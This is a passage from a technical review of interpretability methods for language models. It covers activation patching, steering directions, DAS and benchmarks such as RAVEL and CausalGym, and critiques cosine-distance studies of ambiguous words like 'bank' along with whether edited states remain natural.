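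The river patch has a slightly smaller effect but passes the specificity check. It moves the score far more than patching in a same-sense or unrelated state does, and it makes "flooded" more likely.

### Random directions in practice

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tests whether a direction controls the language in which a model answers by comparing it with random directions of equal length. For each layer, Srivastav computed the main directions of variation in the states of parallel English and Chinese sentences and kept the one that best separated the two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, when the model was answering in English, adding this direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random direction reduced it only to 86.6%.

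However, random pushes moved some larger Qwen models substantially from Chinese toward English. English may be these models' default when they are disturbed, and the financial sense of "bank" could be a similar default. The random-push control therefore matters more for an edit that turns a river sentence into a financial one than for the reverse edit.

The control for a subspace is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, and its effect can be considerable. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports this baseline for the name task in GPT-2, measuring the squared error between the model's preference and the one a simple causal model predicts after the edit. For the order of the names, the error is 16.19 with no intervention, 5.87 with a random subspace, and 2.20 to 2.29 with trained methods. The random subspace thus achieves about three quarters of the trained methods'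 improvement, which a reader without this baseline might credit entirely to training.

Comparisons between methods also need edits of equal size. Srivastav compared the language direction with a difference-of-means method, matching the size of the change relative to the original state. Steering toward Chinese succeeded in 24.5% of cases with the language direction and 11.2% with difference-of-means. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also compared methods at equal edit size, because strength settings aren't comparable across methods. They also rated the text's coherence and found that successful edits often reduced it.

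Srivastav's test of side effects shows that measuring only the intended effect can be misleading. On 200 school-level science questions, a moderate intervention made Qwen reason in Chinese in 98% of its answers, but accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. A strong intervention produced Chinese every time, but no response contained a valid answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists side-effect checks alongside the main measure for each kind of experiment.

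### RAVEL: changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes in its benchmark a test of whether an intervention on one attribute leaves the others unchanged. Its largest group of examples concerns cities, each with a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Suppose an experimenter has found a subspace for the continent and replaces its value in a sentence about Paris with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

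The benchmark scores these requirements separately:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the chosen attribute.
- Isolate is the share after which it keeps the base's value for the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two. The table shows results, in percent, for Llama 2 7B on cities absent from training.

| Method | Cause | Isolate | Average |
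|---|---|---|---|
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Adversarial probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Selected dimensions of the state | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| DAS trained for both goals | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

An edit that did nothing would have a Cause score near 0 and an Isolate score near 100, so its average would be about 50. Several methods in the table have averages close to or below that. On verbs, DAS trained for both goals had almost no effect, with a Cause score of 8.8 and an Isolate score of 90.2. Its average of 49.5 was still close to the 51.8 of ordinary DAS, which had a Cause score of 52.3. The average hides this difference, which is a good reason to report both scores.

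Ordinary DAS changed the continent in 86.4% of cases and left the other attributes unchanged in 67.3%. Training for both goals raised the second figure to 92.1% but lowered the first to 69.2%. The experimenter can partly control this tradeoff. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used this method for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B and sampled the language and the other attributes at a ratio of 5 to 1. An attribute used in training is no longer an independent control, so an experimenter who trains a sense subspace to preserve number should test it on something else, such as tense.

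Some attributes may be impossible to separate. Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Intervening on the continent subspace found by ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because most time zone names in the data begin with the continent. A city's country also determines its continent, so moving Paris to Asia while keeping it in France would make the facts inconsistent. A low Isolate score can therefore reflect sensible connections between facts in the model rather than a crude method.

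### CausalGym: minimal pairs in grammar

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and always swapped a single direction. They derived each direction from 400 examples and tested it on another 100. They measured the effect as the change in the log-odds of the source's word over the base's, which equals S(patched) − S(base). They took the effect at the best position in each layer and averaged over layers.

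They also introduced a control for methods that learn from the model's output. It keeps the two groups of sentences but replaces the right answers with arbitrary words, such as "dog" for singular subjects and "give" for plural ones. No mechanism in the model connects the subject's number to these words, so a method that succeeds on the control task must have created the connection itself. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The results below are for the largest model.

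| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two-group clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On this scale, a value of 2.91 multiplies the odds by about 18, and a value of 9.95 multiplies them by about 21,000. DAS has by far the largest effect but is less selective than the probe and the difference of means. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from access to the model's output during training.

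The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAS. A probe or a difference of means gives the same direction in both tasks because it never uses the answer words, while DAS is trained again on "dog" and "give". If DAS can fit these words too, a large effect from it is weaker evidence than the same effect from a difference of means, though the direction it found for "is" and "are" may still be genuine. For "bank", the experimenter can run this control by training a second direction to produce "dog" after river sentences and "give" after financial ones.

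### Where the methods stand now

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on several tasks, including multiple-choice questions, addition, the name task and part of RAVEL. The RAVEL score is how often the output is right after a swap. Half of the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so a method that changes nothing would again score about 50%.

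Later that year, a public competition used the same benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that one team improved on DAS by adding a nonlinear step. The table gives accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
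| Sparse autoencoder | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Selected dimensions | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with a nonlinear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain dimensions of the state in this task and most of the others. The gains from the nonlinear step are large, but Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods may learn the category themselves instead of finding it in the model. They ask for more controls, and the arbitrary-answer task from CausalGym would be an obvious one.

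On country and language, the nonlinear variants from 2025 still appear to be ahead of the methods published in 2026. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents MFA, which learns local regions of the state space without labels and then selects among the parts it found. MFA beat DAS on continents, and in Llama-3.1-8B it came within two points of DAS on the benchmark's other tasks. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) trails DAS on all three attributes in both models.

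Small differences in such rankings may not mean much. When *Programmable Semantic Interventions* repeated DAS on the identity of the name in the name task, the error was 2.93, against the official 2.08. Simply swapping the full outputs of selected attention heads gives 2.82 in the official results, so DAS can rank best or worst depending on who runs it.

### A label and the decision that depends on it

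A direction may track a category well without influencing the behaviour that the category should affect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied this in *Representation Without Control*, using the finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have realized, for instance by closing the account. Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts to build a direction in Gemma 3 4B that points from paper outcomes toward realized ones.

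The direction separated the two kinds of prompt well. The realized version lay further along it in 91.1% of 756 held-out pairs and in 26 of 28 pairs that a different model had written. The researchers then added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing toward "realized" at four strengths raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was zero. Pushing the other way also raised the average, by 12 francs. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects, so the small increases look more like a general disturbance to the model. Reversing the sign is an easy control for any sense direction.

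The observational data would have suggested otherwise. Without any intervention, prompts one standard deviation further along the direction had bets 84 francs higher. Adjusting for the topic, the amount and other properties of the prompts reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant.

Walsh and Barkett also tested whether the direction changes how the model labels a prompt. The model chose "realized" over "paper" in 14.0% of cases without an edit, 19.8% with a push toward "realized" and 12.0% with a push away. Both shifts have the expected sign, but accuracy was only 52% even without an edit, some prompts contained the instruction twice, and this test used a direction built from all the data.

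This makes the failure to change the bets harder to interpret. Walsh and Barkett argue that an edit that was merely too weak would still have produced some reversal. But if the edit hardly shifts the label, it may not have changed how the model represents the situation, so there was little reason to expect the bets to change. The study tested one layer and one position, and reports no margins of error. It would be more convincing if the edit had clearly shifted the label without changing the bets. In the "bank" example, the experimenter can likewise ask the model which kind of bank the sentence means, and separately check whether "flooded" becomes more likely.

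### Words as the unit of analysis

Suppose an experiment has 10 ambiguous words with 20 sentence pairs each. The 200 results are not independent, because a direction that works in one sentence about "bats" probably works in the next. If ρ is the correlation between two results for the same word and m is the number of pairs per word, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

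With ρ = 0.5, D is 10.5, and the 200 pairs provide about as much information as 19 independent pairs. Adding more sentences per word would barely increase that number, so a larger effective sample requires more words.

RAVEL shows how much the two kinds of generalization can differ. A linear classifier on Llama 2 7B's states predicted latitude with 100% accuracy on new prompts about cities it was trained on, but with only 18% accuracy on new cities. For countries, the figures were 100% and 78%. A classifier can memorize the latitude of each city it has seen, and a sense direction could similarly work only for the words in its training set.

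The simplest remedy is to average the results within each word and analyse one number per word. That number should be the effect of the edit minus the effect of the control, since a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two effects differ. If 10 words all shift in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.002. With five words, the lowest possible p-value is 0.06, so the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold. A study of "bank" alone can treat cues or sentence frames as its units.

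### Searching many layers

Testing 12 layers at three positions gives 36 chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold 84% of the time even if no edit had a real effect. Dividing the threshold by 36 corrects for this, but it is too strict when neighbouring layers give similar results.

Shuffling the labels gives a better correction. For each shuffle, the experimenter recomputes the effect at all 36 places and records only the largest. The largest effect with the real labels must then exceed 95% of the recorded values. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose the layer using some of the words and test it once on the others.

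It also helps to report results for more than the best layer. Mueller and colleagues give both the best layer's result and the average, which can differ widely. When they swapped the whole state in Qwen-2.5 to change the answer to a multiple-choice question, accuracy was 99% in the best layer and 35% on average.

### Reporting what was left out

Most of these studies analyse only examples that the model gets right before the edit. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the model fails on either prompt. For Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 of the 6,828 cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations in RAVEL, choosing those on which the model was most accurate. This is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, but the results describe facts that the model recalls accurately. Studies of word senses could also usefully report whether the exclusions removed every example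 of some words.

Dropping examples after the edit is riskier because the edit determines which ones remain. In Srivastav's science test, accuracy under the moderate push was 80.5% across all questions but 92.5% across those with a valid answer, so counting only valid answers makes the push look harmless. The prompts in the betting study required exactly two whole numbers, but 222 of 648 responses under the reversed push did not meet this requirement. The failure rate was 49% for prompts written by one language model and 21% for those written by another, so dropping these responses also changed the mix of prompts. Next-word probabilities avoid the problem because the model assigns a probability to both "flooded" and "robbed" after every edit.

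## Comparing distances between senses with causal effects

Many studies of ambiguous words don't intervene on a word's states but measure the distance between them in sentences where the word has different senses. They take a larger distance as a sign that the model separates the senses more clearly. This method takes little compute, since one run per sentence gives the states at every layer. But the distance reflects every difference between two states, including those that later layers don't use.

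The usual measure is cosine distance:

d(h₁, h₂) = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two states, not on their lengths. It is 0 for states that point in the same direction, 1 for states at right angles and 2 for states that point in opposite directions.

### Distances within and between senses

A distance of 0.3 between a river "bank" and a financial "bank" means little by itself, because two financial uses may also be 0.3 apart. Marques and colleagues therefore use the silhouette score, which compares the two kinds of distance. For one state, let a be its average distance to other states with the same sense and b its average distance to states with the other sense. Then

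s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A score of 0 means that the state is equally close to its own sense and the other, and the maximum is 1.

They compute the score from the full states because a two-dimensional plot can make groups look more or less separate than they are. They also compare only two senses at a time. With three or more, the standard formula uses the distance to the nearest other sense, so adding a third sense of "current" can lower another sense's score even though that sense's states have not changed. The score should show no separation at the embedding, because context has not yet changed the states there.

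Two senses can also be easy to tell apart when distances barely distinguish them. Suppose the first number in a state varies from −10 to 10 with the topic of the sentence, while the second is 1 for the river sense and −1 for the financial one. Two river states will often be farther apart than a river state and a financial one, yet the second number always identifies the sense. The senses are linearly separable, meaning some weighted sum of the state's numbers is above a threshold for one sense and below it for the other. As with any trained direction, the experimenter has to test this sum on new sentences.

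### A large shared component

The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, so they look almost identical, but this is because they share the same first coordinate, 10. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

Such a small distance can accompany a large difference in predictions. Suppose these are final states, and the logit of "flooded" is 1.5 times the second number while that of "robbed" is −1.5 times it. The logits are then 3 and −3, a gap of 6, even though the cosine distance is only 0.02.

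Real states often share a large component of this kind, so even unrelated words have similar directions. Researchers call this anisotropy, and a few very large entries in the state can cause it. Subtracting a mean helps only if the mean comes from many varied states. If it comes from just two states, subtracting it makes them exact opposites. Another correction subtracts the average similarity between random words at the same layer. This makes layers easier to compare but doesn't change which pairs within a layer are closest.

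### The choice of inner product

Cosine distance uses the ordinary dot product, which weights every number in the state equally. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that training does not favor this weighting over others. A model computes a word's logit as the dot product of the model's final state and that word's output vector. Dividing the first number of every final state by 10 and multiplying the first number of every output vector by 10 leaves all the logits, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. But the two states above become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.

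They propose choosing an inner product (a generalized dot product) that puts independent concepts at right angles. Male or female and English or French are independent in this sense, because a word can have any combination of the two. If such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, one suitable choice for two directions u and v among the output vectors is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. They call this a causal inner product. For a difference δ between two final states, the corresponding squared length is δᵀCδ, which is the variance of the logit changes that δ causes across the vocabulary. A component that raises every logit by the same amount then has no length at all. The requirement allows other choices too, and the researchers picked the simplest.

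In LLaMA-2 7B, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly at right angles to one another under this inner product. Moving final states in the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

The successor to this work, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, objects that logit differences are not probabilities. A large change in the logits of very unlikely words hardly affects the prediction. The paper instead defines closeness by the KL divergence between predictions, which for a small difference δ is about

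D ≈ ½ δᵀC(h)δ

C(h) is again the covariance of the output vectors, but with each word weighted by its current probability. After "The savings bank was", a difference that affects only French words would have almost no length. The length of the same δ can also vary between sentences, so no fixed inner product is right for all of them.

This matters for steering. In an experiment on shifting Gemma-3-4B's prediction from "maintain" to "maintains", adding a probe's direction in the ordinary way also gave considerable probability to unrelated words such as "to". Taking small steps and correcting the direction of each with C(h) moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains" more directly.

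Both papers deal only with the output step. After layer 6, later attention and MLP layers still process the state at "bank", and neither paper gives a distance that accounts for this. A patch directly measures the effect of the difference between the senses.

### Distances that shrink while predictions diverge

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* uses both distances and patching to study ambiguous words. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Besides the homonyms, they included 97 candidate sentence pairs for words like "mouse", which have acquired a newer, related meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them.

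They prepared separate sentences for the two experiments. For the distances, they kept pairs whose next-token predictions had a KL divergence above 0.5, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs per model. For patching, they used the stricter filter described earlier, which also required less than 40% overlap between the top predictions. Between 86 and 94 pairs of the "mouse" type passed the distance filter, and 25 to 36 passed the patching filter.

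The table shows the results for homonyms. Distances are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other models. Overlap is the share of the top ten predictions after a patch that match the source's, averaged here over both directions of copying.

| Model | Distance: early | Distance: middle | Distance: late | Overlap: early | Overlap: middle | Overlap: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
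| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

In all three models, the distance peaks in the middle layers and then shrinks. Scott and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the target's state at each layer directly into next-word probabilities. These predictions kept diverging, and in GPT-2 their average KL divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. Words like "mouse" showed the same pattern.

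Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still distinguish the senses, but in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. They present the patching result as causal evidence that the late states determine the output even as those states move closer together.

### Problems with the distances

In many of the sentences used to measure distance, the cue to the target word's sense comes after the target. For example, one pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". At "bank", the models have processed only "The bank" in the first sentence and "I need to go to the bank" in the second, so the distance reflects only position and the wording before the target.

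Two pairs that passed the filter for all three models have the same text up to the target: "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", and "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing". Within each pair, the distance is exactly 0 at every layer, and so is the divergence between predictions at the target. The filter must therefore have used predictions at a later word.

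The study also doesn't report distances between two uses with the same sense. Its only control, in Llama, compares words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These distances are smaller than the homonym distances (medians of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers), and Scott and colleagues take this as evidence that the homonym distances reflect meaning. But reordering a sentence changes a word's context much less than writing a new sentence does.

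The control also weakens the main finding. In Llama, the median distance falls from the middle to the late layers by 12% for homonyms and by 15% for the reordered words, most of which keep their meaning. The late decrease is therefore not specific to ambiguous words.

The growing divergence may be partly an artifact. The logit lens, as the paper describes it, leaves out the rescaling that a model applies to its final state. States usually get longer with depth, which makes all logit differences larger. If "flooded" and "robbed" are the only possible words, the KL divergence between the predictions from the earlier states (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 2.7. Doubling the length of both states raises it to 6.0, while the cosine distance stays at 0.02. In Llama, some late divergences were not finite because the computed predictions put almost all the probability on one token, which a model's real prediction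 rarely does after a word like "bank".

### Finding the scored position

Scott and colleagues do not state the position at which they read the patched predictions, but an overlap of 0.95 or more across the late layers is possible only if they patched and scored the same position. As explained earlier, the architecture then guarantees near-complete transfer for any word, so the late-layer result isn't evidence about word senses.

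The study's second measure has a similar problem. According to the text, the swap ratio divides the change caused by the patch by the divergence between the two unpatched predictions. The formula instead divides by the divergence that remains between the patched prediction and the source's:

ratio = D(patched ‖ base) / D(patched ‖ source)

The reported values match the formula rather than the definition in the text, under which a complete transfer would give a ratio of 1. Typical values in the late layers are about 600 to 1,300. Ratios this large show only that little divergence remains, not that the effects are enormous. If the patched prediction diverges by 2 from the base prediction, for example, a remaining divergence of 0.02 gives a ratio of 100 and one of 0.002 gives 1,000, though both transfers are nearly complete.

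The patching sentences are better than the distance sentences because most put the cue before the homonym, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". However, most of the homonym pairs that passed the filter for GPT-2 change the word's part of speech, as in "Please read my book" and "Please help me book a flight". The filter favours such pairs because nouns and verbs tend to be followed by very different words. The pair "The brown bat" and "The wooden bat" did not pass for any model.

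In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set a layer's states to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences remained in later layers. In Llama, this lowered the cosine distances by only 4–14% but removed at least 95% of the divergence between predictions. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing early layers removed nearly all of both the distance and the divergence, and zeroing late layers removed little of either. They could not explain the contrast. Zeroing a whole state removes far more than the word's sense and can break a model, so these results don't show which layers determine a word's meaning.

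### What survives

Patching in the middle layers reproduces 66–79% of the source's top predictions, depending on the model and direction, even though later layers can still draw on the base sentence. So by the middle of the network, the state at the word already largely determines what the model predicts next. It is unclear how much of this is due to the word's meaning, because there are no same-sense patches and many of the patches change the word's part of speech.

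The general warning about cosine distance also holds, though it follows from the arithmetic of shared components and needs no experiment. The study does not establish that the late layers store senses in an unusual form. Subtracting the mean or training a linear classifier might easily reveal the senses, and Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they did neither. They argue that anisotropy in left-to-right models is strongest in the middle layers, so correcting for it should make the peak there higher. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address the cues or the missing same-sense distances.

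A fairer test could use both same-sense pairs and the pairs described earlier, such as "The river bank was" and "The savings bank was", and read the patched predictions at "was". It would have to leave out the last layers, where a patch at "bank" no longer affects the prediction at "was".

### Homonyms in 21 models

One study, *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025), does include same-sense distances. It used 100 English homonyms with two senses each, and GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each sense. The study measured angles because equal changes in cosine can correspond to very different changes in angle. A fall in cosine from 1.00 to 0.98 is a change of about 11 degrees, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 is little more than one degree.

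Their disambiguation score is

D = (same-sense similarity − baseline) − (cross-sense similarity − baseline)

Similarity here is 90 degrees minus the angle between two states. Each baseline corrects for anisotropy and is the average similarity between random words from the corresponding sentences. If same-sense uses are 40 degrees apart, cross-sense uses are 55 degrees apart, and the baselines are equal, the score is 15.

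| Model | Highest score | Layer, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9.6 | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL | 15.8 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0 | 29% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 25.3 | 50% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the score peaks fairly early and then falls, so the late shrinkage persists even with a same-sense comparison. In GPT-2, the best layers come late, and in the two largest versions the last layer is best. The pattern that Scott and colleagues found in all three of their models therefore does not hold for every model.

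DeBERTa, a masked model, scores highest, ahead of left-to-right models about 16 times its size. Some of this advantage may come from cues that follow the word, which only a masked model can use.

Ma and colleagues also found that English senses with different parts of speech are generally farther apart than senses that share one. They state the reverse in their conclusion, but both their results and their discussion report the finding as given here. Pairs like "my book" and "book a flight" therefore probably inflate the distances that Scott and colleagues report, too.

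None of these scores shows that a model uses the separation. They are most useful for choosing which layers to patch first.

### Angle and length

Cosine distance ignores vector length, which is harmless only if length has little effect on predictions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 144 prompts that give a starting month and a number of months to add, such as "Four months from March is".

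The first interventions steered with differences of means. Changing the number or the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the last token's state toward the states that precede a different answer worked mainly in the last third. The next interventions changed only one property at a time. The angle-only edit gave a state the average direction of the target group and kept its original length. The length-only edit kept the state's direction and gave it the group's average length.

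At the last token, the angle-only edit worked in roughly the last third of the layers, while the length-only edit failed everywhere. This suggests that in late layers, direction influences which month the model predicts much more than length does.

This result is nearly guaranteed for the final layer. Haim and McNamee explain that the length of the final state multiplies all the logits, which makes the prediction more or less certain but cannot change which month ranks first. These models also rescale the final state before computing logits, which removes even the effect on certainty. Length could matter more in earlier layers, where it determines how much the state contributes relative to what later layers add.

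The angle-only edit also failed at the number and the starting month in every layer, which is harder to explain. The number comes before the month, so its state is the same in all 12 prompts with that number. Adding the difference of means therefore turns the state for "Four" into exactly the state for "Five". The angle-only edit produces the state for "Five" rescaled to the length of the state for "Four". Unless the lengths differ greatly, the two edits should have had similar effects, but only adding the difference of means worked in the early layers. The claim that early directions have no effect by themselves needs an independent check.

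Haim and McNamee also compared distances with predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text. In roughly the last third of the layers, tokens with larger angles between their states tended to have predictions that differed more. Euclidean distance, which also depends on length, had no stable relation to the predictions.

Haim and McNamee compared pairs of tokens within one layer, while Scott and colleagues, who found late angles uninformative, compared average distances across layers. Both findings can hold, because angles can rank pairs correctly within a layer even if the whole scale shrinks in the next one. For "bank", it is therefore safer to test whether pairs with larger distances also have larger patching effects at the same layer than to compare a distance of 0.63 in a middle layer with one of 0.42 near the end.

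### Training on one use and testing on others

The perturbation method of Rozner and Shain, which tests how training on one sentence spreads to others, avoids distances altogether. For example, the researchers train a masked model to fill the gap in "A ___ quacks" with "glam" instead of "duck", usually in one to five training steps. The training minimises

L = log p(duck) − log p(glam)

They then measure how far the preference has shifted in a different sentence:

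T = log [p′(glam) / p(glam)] + log [p(duck) / p′(duck)]

where p is the probability before training and p′ the probability after it. Suppose that in "The ___ led her ducklings", "glam" rises from 0.01% to 1% and "duck" falls from 20% to 10%. Then T is 4.6 + 0.7 = 5.3. If the model treats the animal and the food differently, T should be lower in a sentence about roast duck.

Rozner and Shain applied this to the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20, with 100 sentences per noun balanced across its senses. They scored how well the amount of spread separates same-sense pairs of sentences from different-sense pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they scored cosine similarity the same way.

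| Model | Perturbation | Same, untrained model | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Perturbation beats the best cosine layer in three of the five models, even though the researchers picked that layer by its results on the same data. In models with random weights, perturbation stays close to chance, an advantage over trained subspace searches, which can find effective directions in random networks too. In all five models, cosine similarity does worse in the last layer than in its best one, which is another reason not to judge a model by its final layer alone.

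The spread is a causal effect of training, but it is weaker evidence about the model's state at an ambiguous word. The model doesn't see the target word when predicting it, so the test compares contexts in which the model predicts "duck". Two sentences about ponds and feathers may share the effect because of their topic. Checking whether training also makes "glam" more likely in place of "goose" would help separate topic from word sense.

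The method also doesn't locate the information within the model. Rozner and Shain let training change all of the model's weights, and they note that the result does not show how the model encodes the senses or how to switch between them. They suggest restricting training to particular layers as a next step.

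## Checking that an edited state is one the model could produce

During training, a model's later layers adapt to the states its earlier layers produce from text. If an experimenter edits a state so that it no longer resembles any of these states, the later layers still compute a prediction, but that prediction may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary sentences.

### How an edit leaves the natural states

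Suppose a state has two numbers, and the natural states for one category fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the disc, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem entirely. Subspace swaps such as DAS can have the same problem. A swap is safe only if every value of the swapped part can occur with every value of the rest. For example, the state at the token "bank" may never combine the river sense with a financial topic.

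Adding a difference of means moves the average river state exactly onto the average financial state, but the river states keep their positions relative to one another. If the financial states are spread out differently, many shifted states land outside the region the financial states occupy.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how well one shift, shared by all states, accounts for the effect of changing the prompt. They gave six open models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as one asking for a text's topic and another asking for its emotion. They then built a map in steps from the states under the first prompt to those under the second. On held-out items, the shared shift explained more of the difference than any further step. But only a map that could also mix the dimensions of the state came close to reproducing how the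 second set of states was arranged.

### A natural state in the wrong sentence

Patching a whole state can still place it in a context that could not have produced it. The state of "bank" in "The river bank was" is natural by definition, but no sentence produces it directly after "The savings". The whole-state swaps in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* combine two contexts in the same way. Cheng and Kriegeskorte note that patching in a state from the second prompt differs from running the model on that prompt, since the surrounding context still comes from the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context.

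If a state of "bank" from a river sentence is patched into a sentence containing "savings", comparing it with other states of "bank" can't reveal the mismatch, because it is one of them. The mismatch may appear after attention combines the river state with information from "savings", so it is worth comparing the states at "bank" a few layers higher, and those at "was", with natural states from the same layers and positions. Using a neutral base sentence such as "The old bank was", or patching the cue along with the word, should reduce the conflict.

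### Departures in three common methods

Grant and colleagues tested whether common methods produce unnatural states. They shifted states from 100 contexts at four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by differences of means. They passed 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model through a sparse autoencoder. They also swapped learned subspaces in 1,000 states of another Llama-based model, using the variant of DAS that learns how much of each coordinate to swap.

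Each edited state had a natural counterpart that the edit was supposed to match. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This was true even of the autoencoder, whose output is only meant to reproduce the original state. Grant and colleagues stress that these differences don't by themselves invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them.

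### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from the states a model naturally produces is harmless if it doesn't change the output of later layers. If a layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the departure v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's output is the same. A departure can also be harmless when later layers depend only on the sign of a number in the state. Changing that number from 5 to 2 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

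The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways: units or directions that are inactive on natural states but affect the output after an edit. Their example is a small network that takes a state of four numbers and computes three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above 0 means class A. Each class has two natural states. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the shift from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

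| State | Four numbers | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
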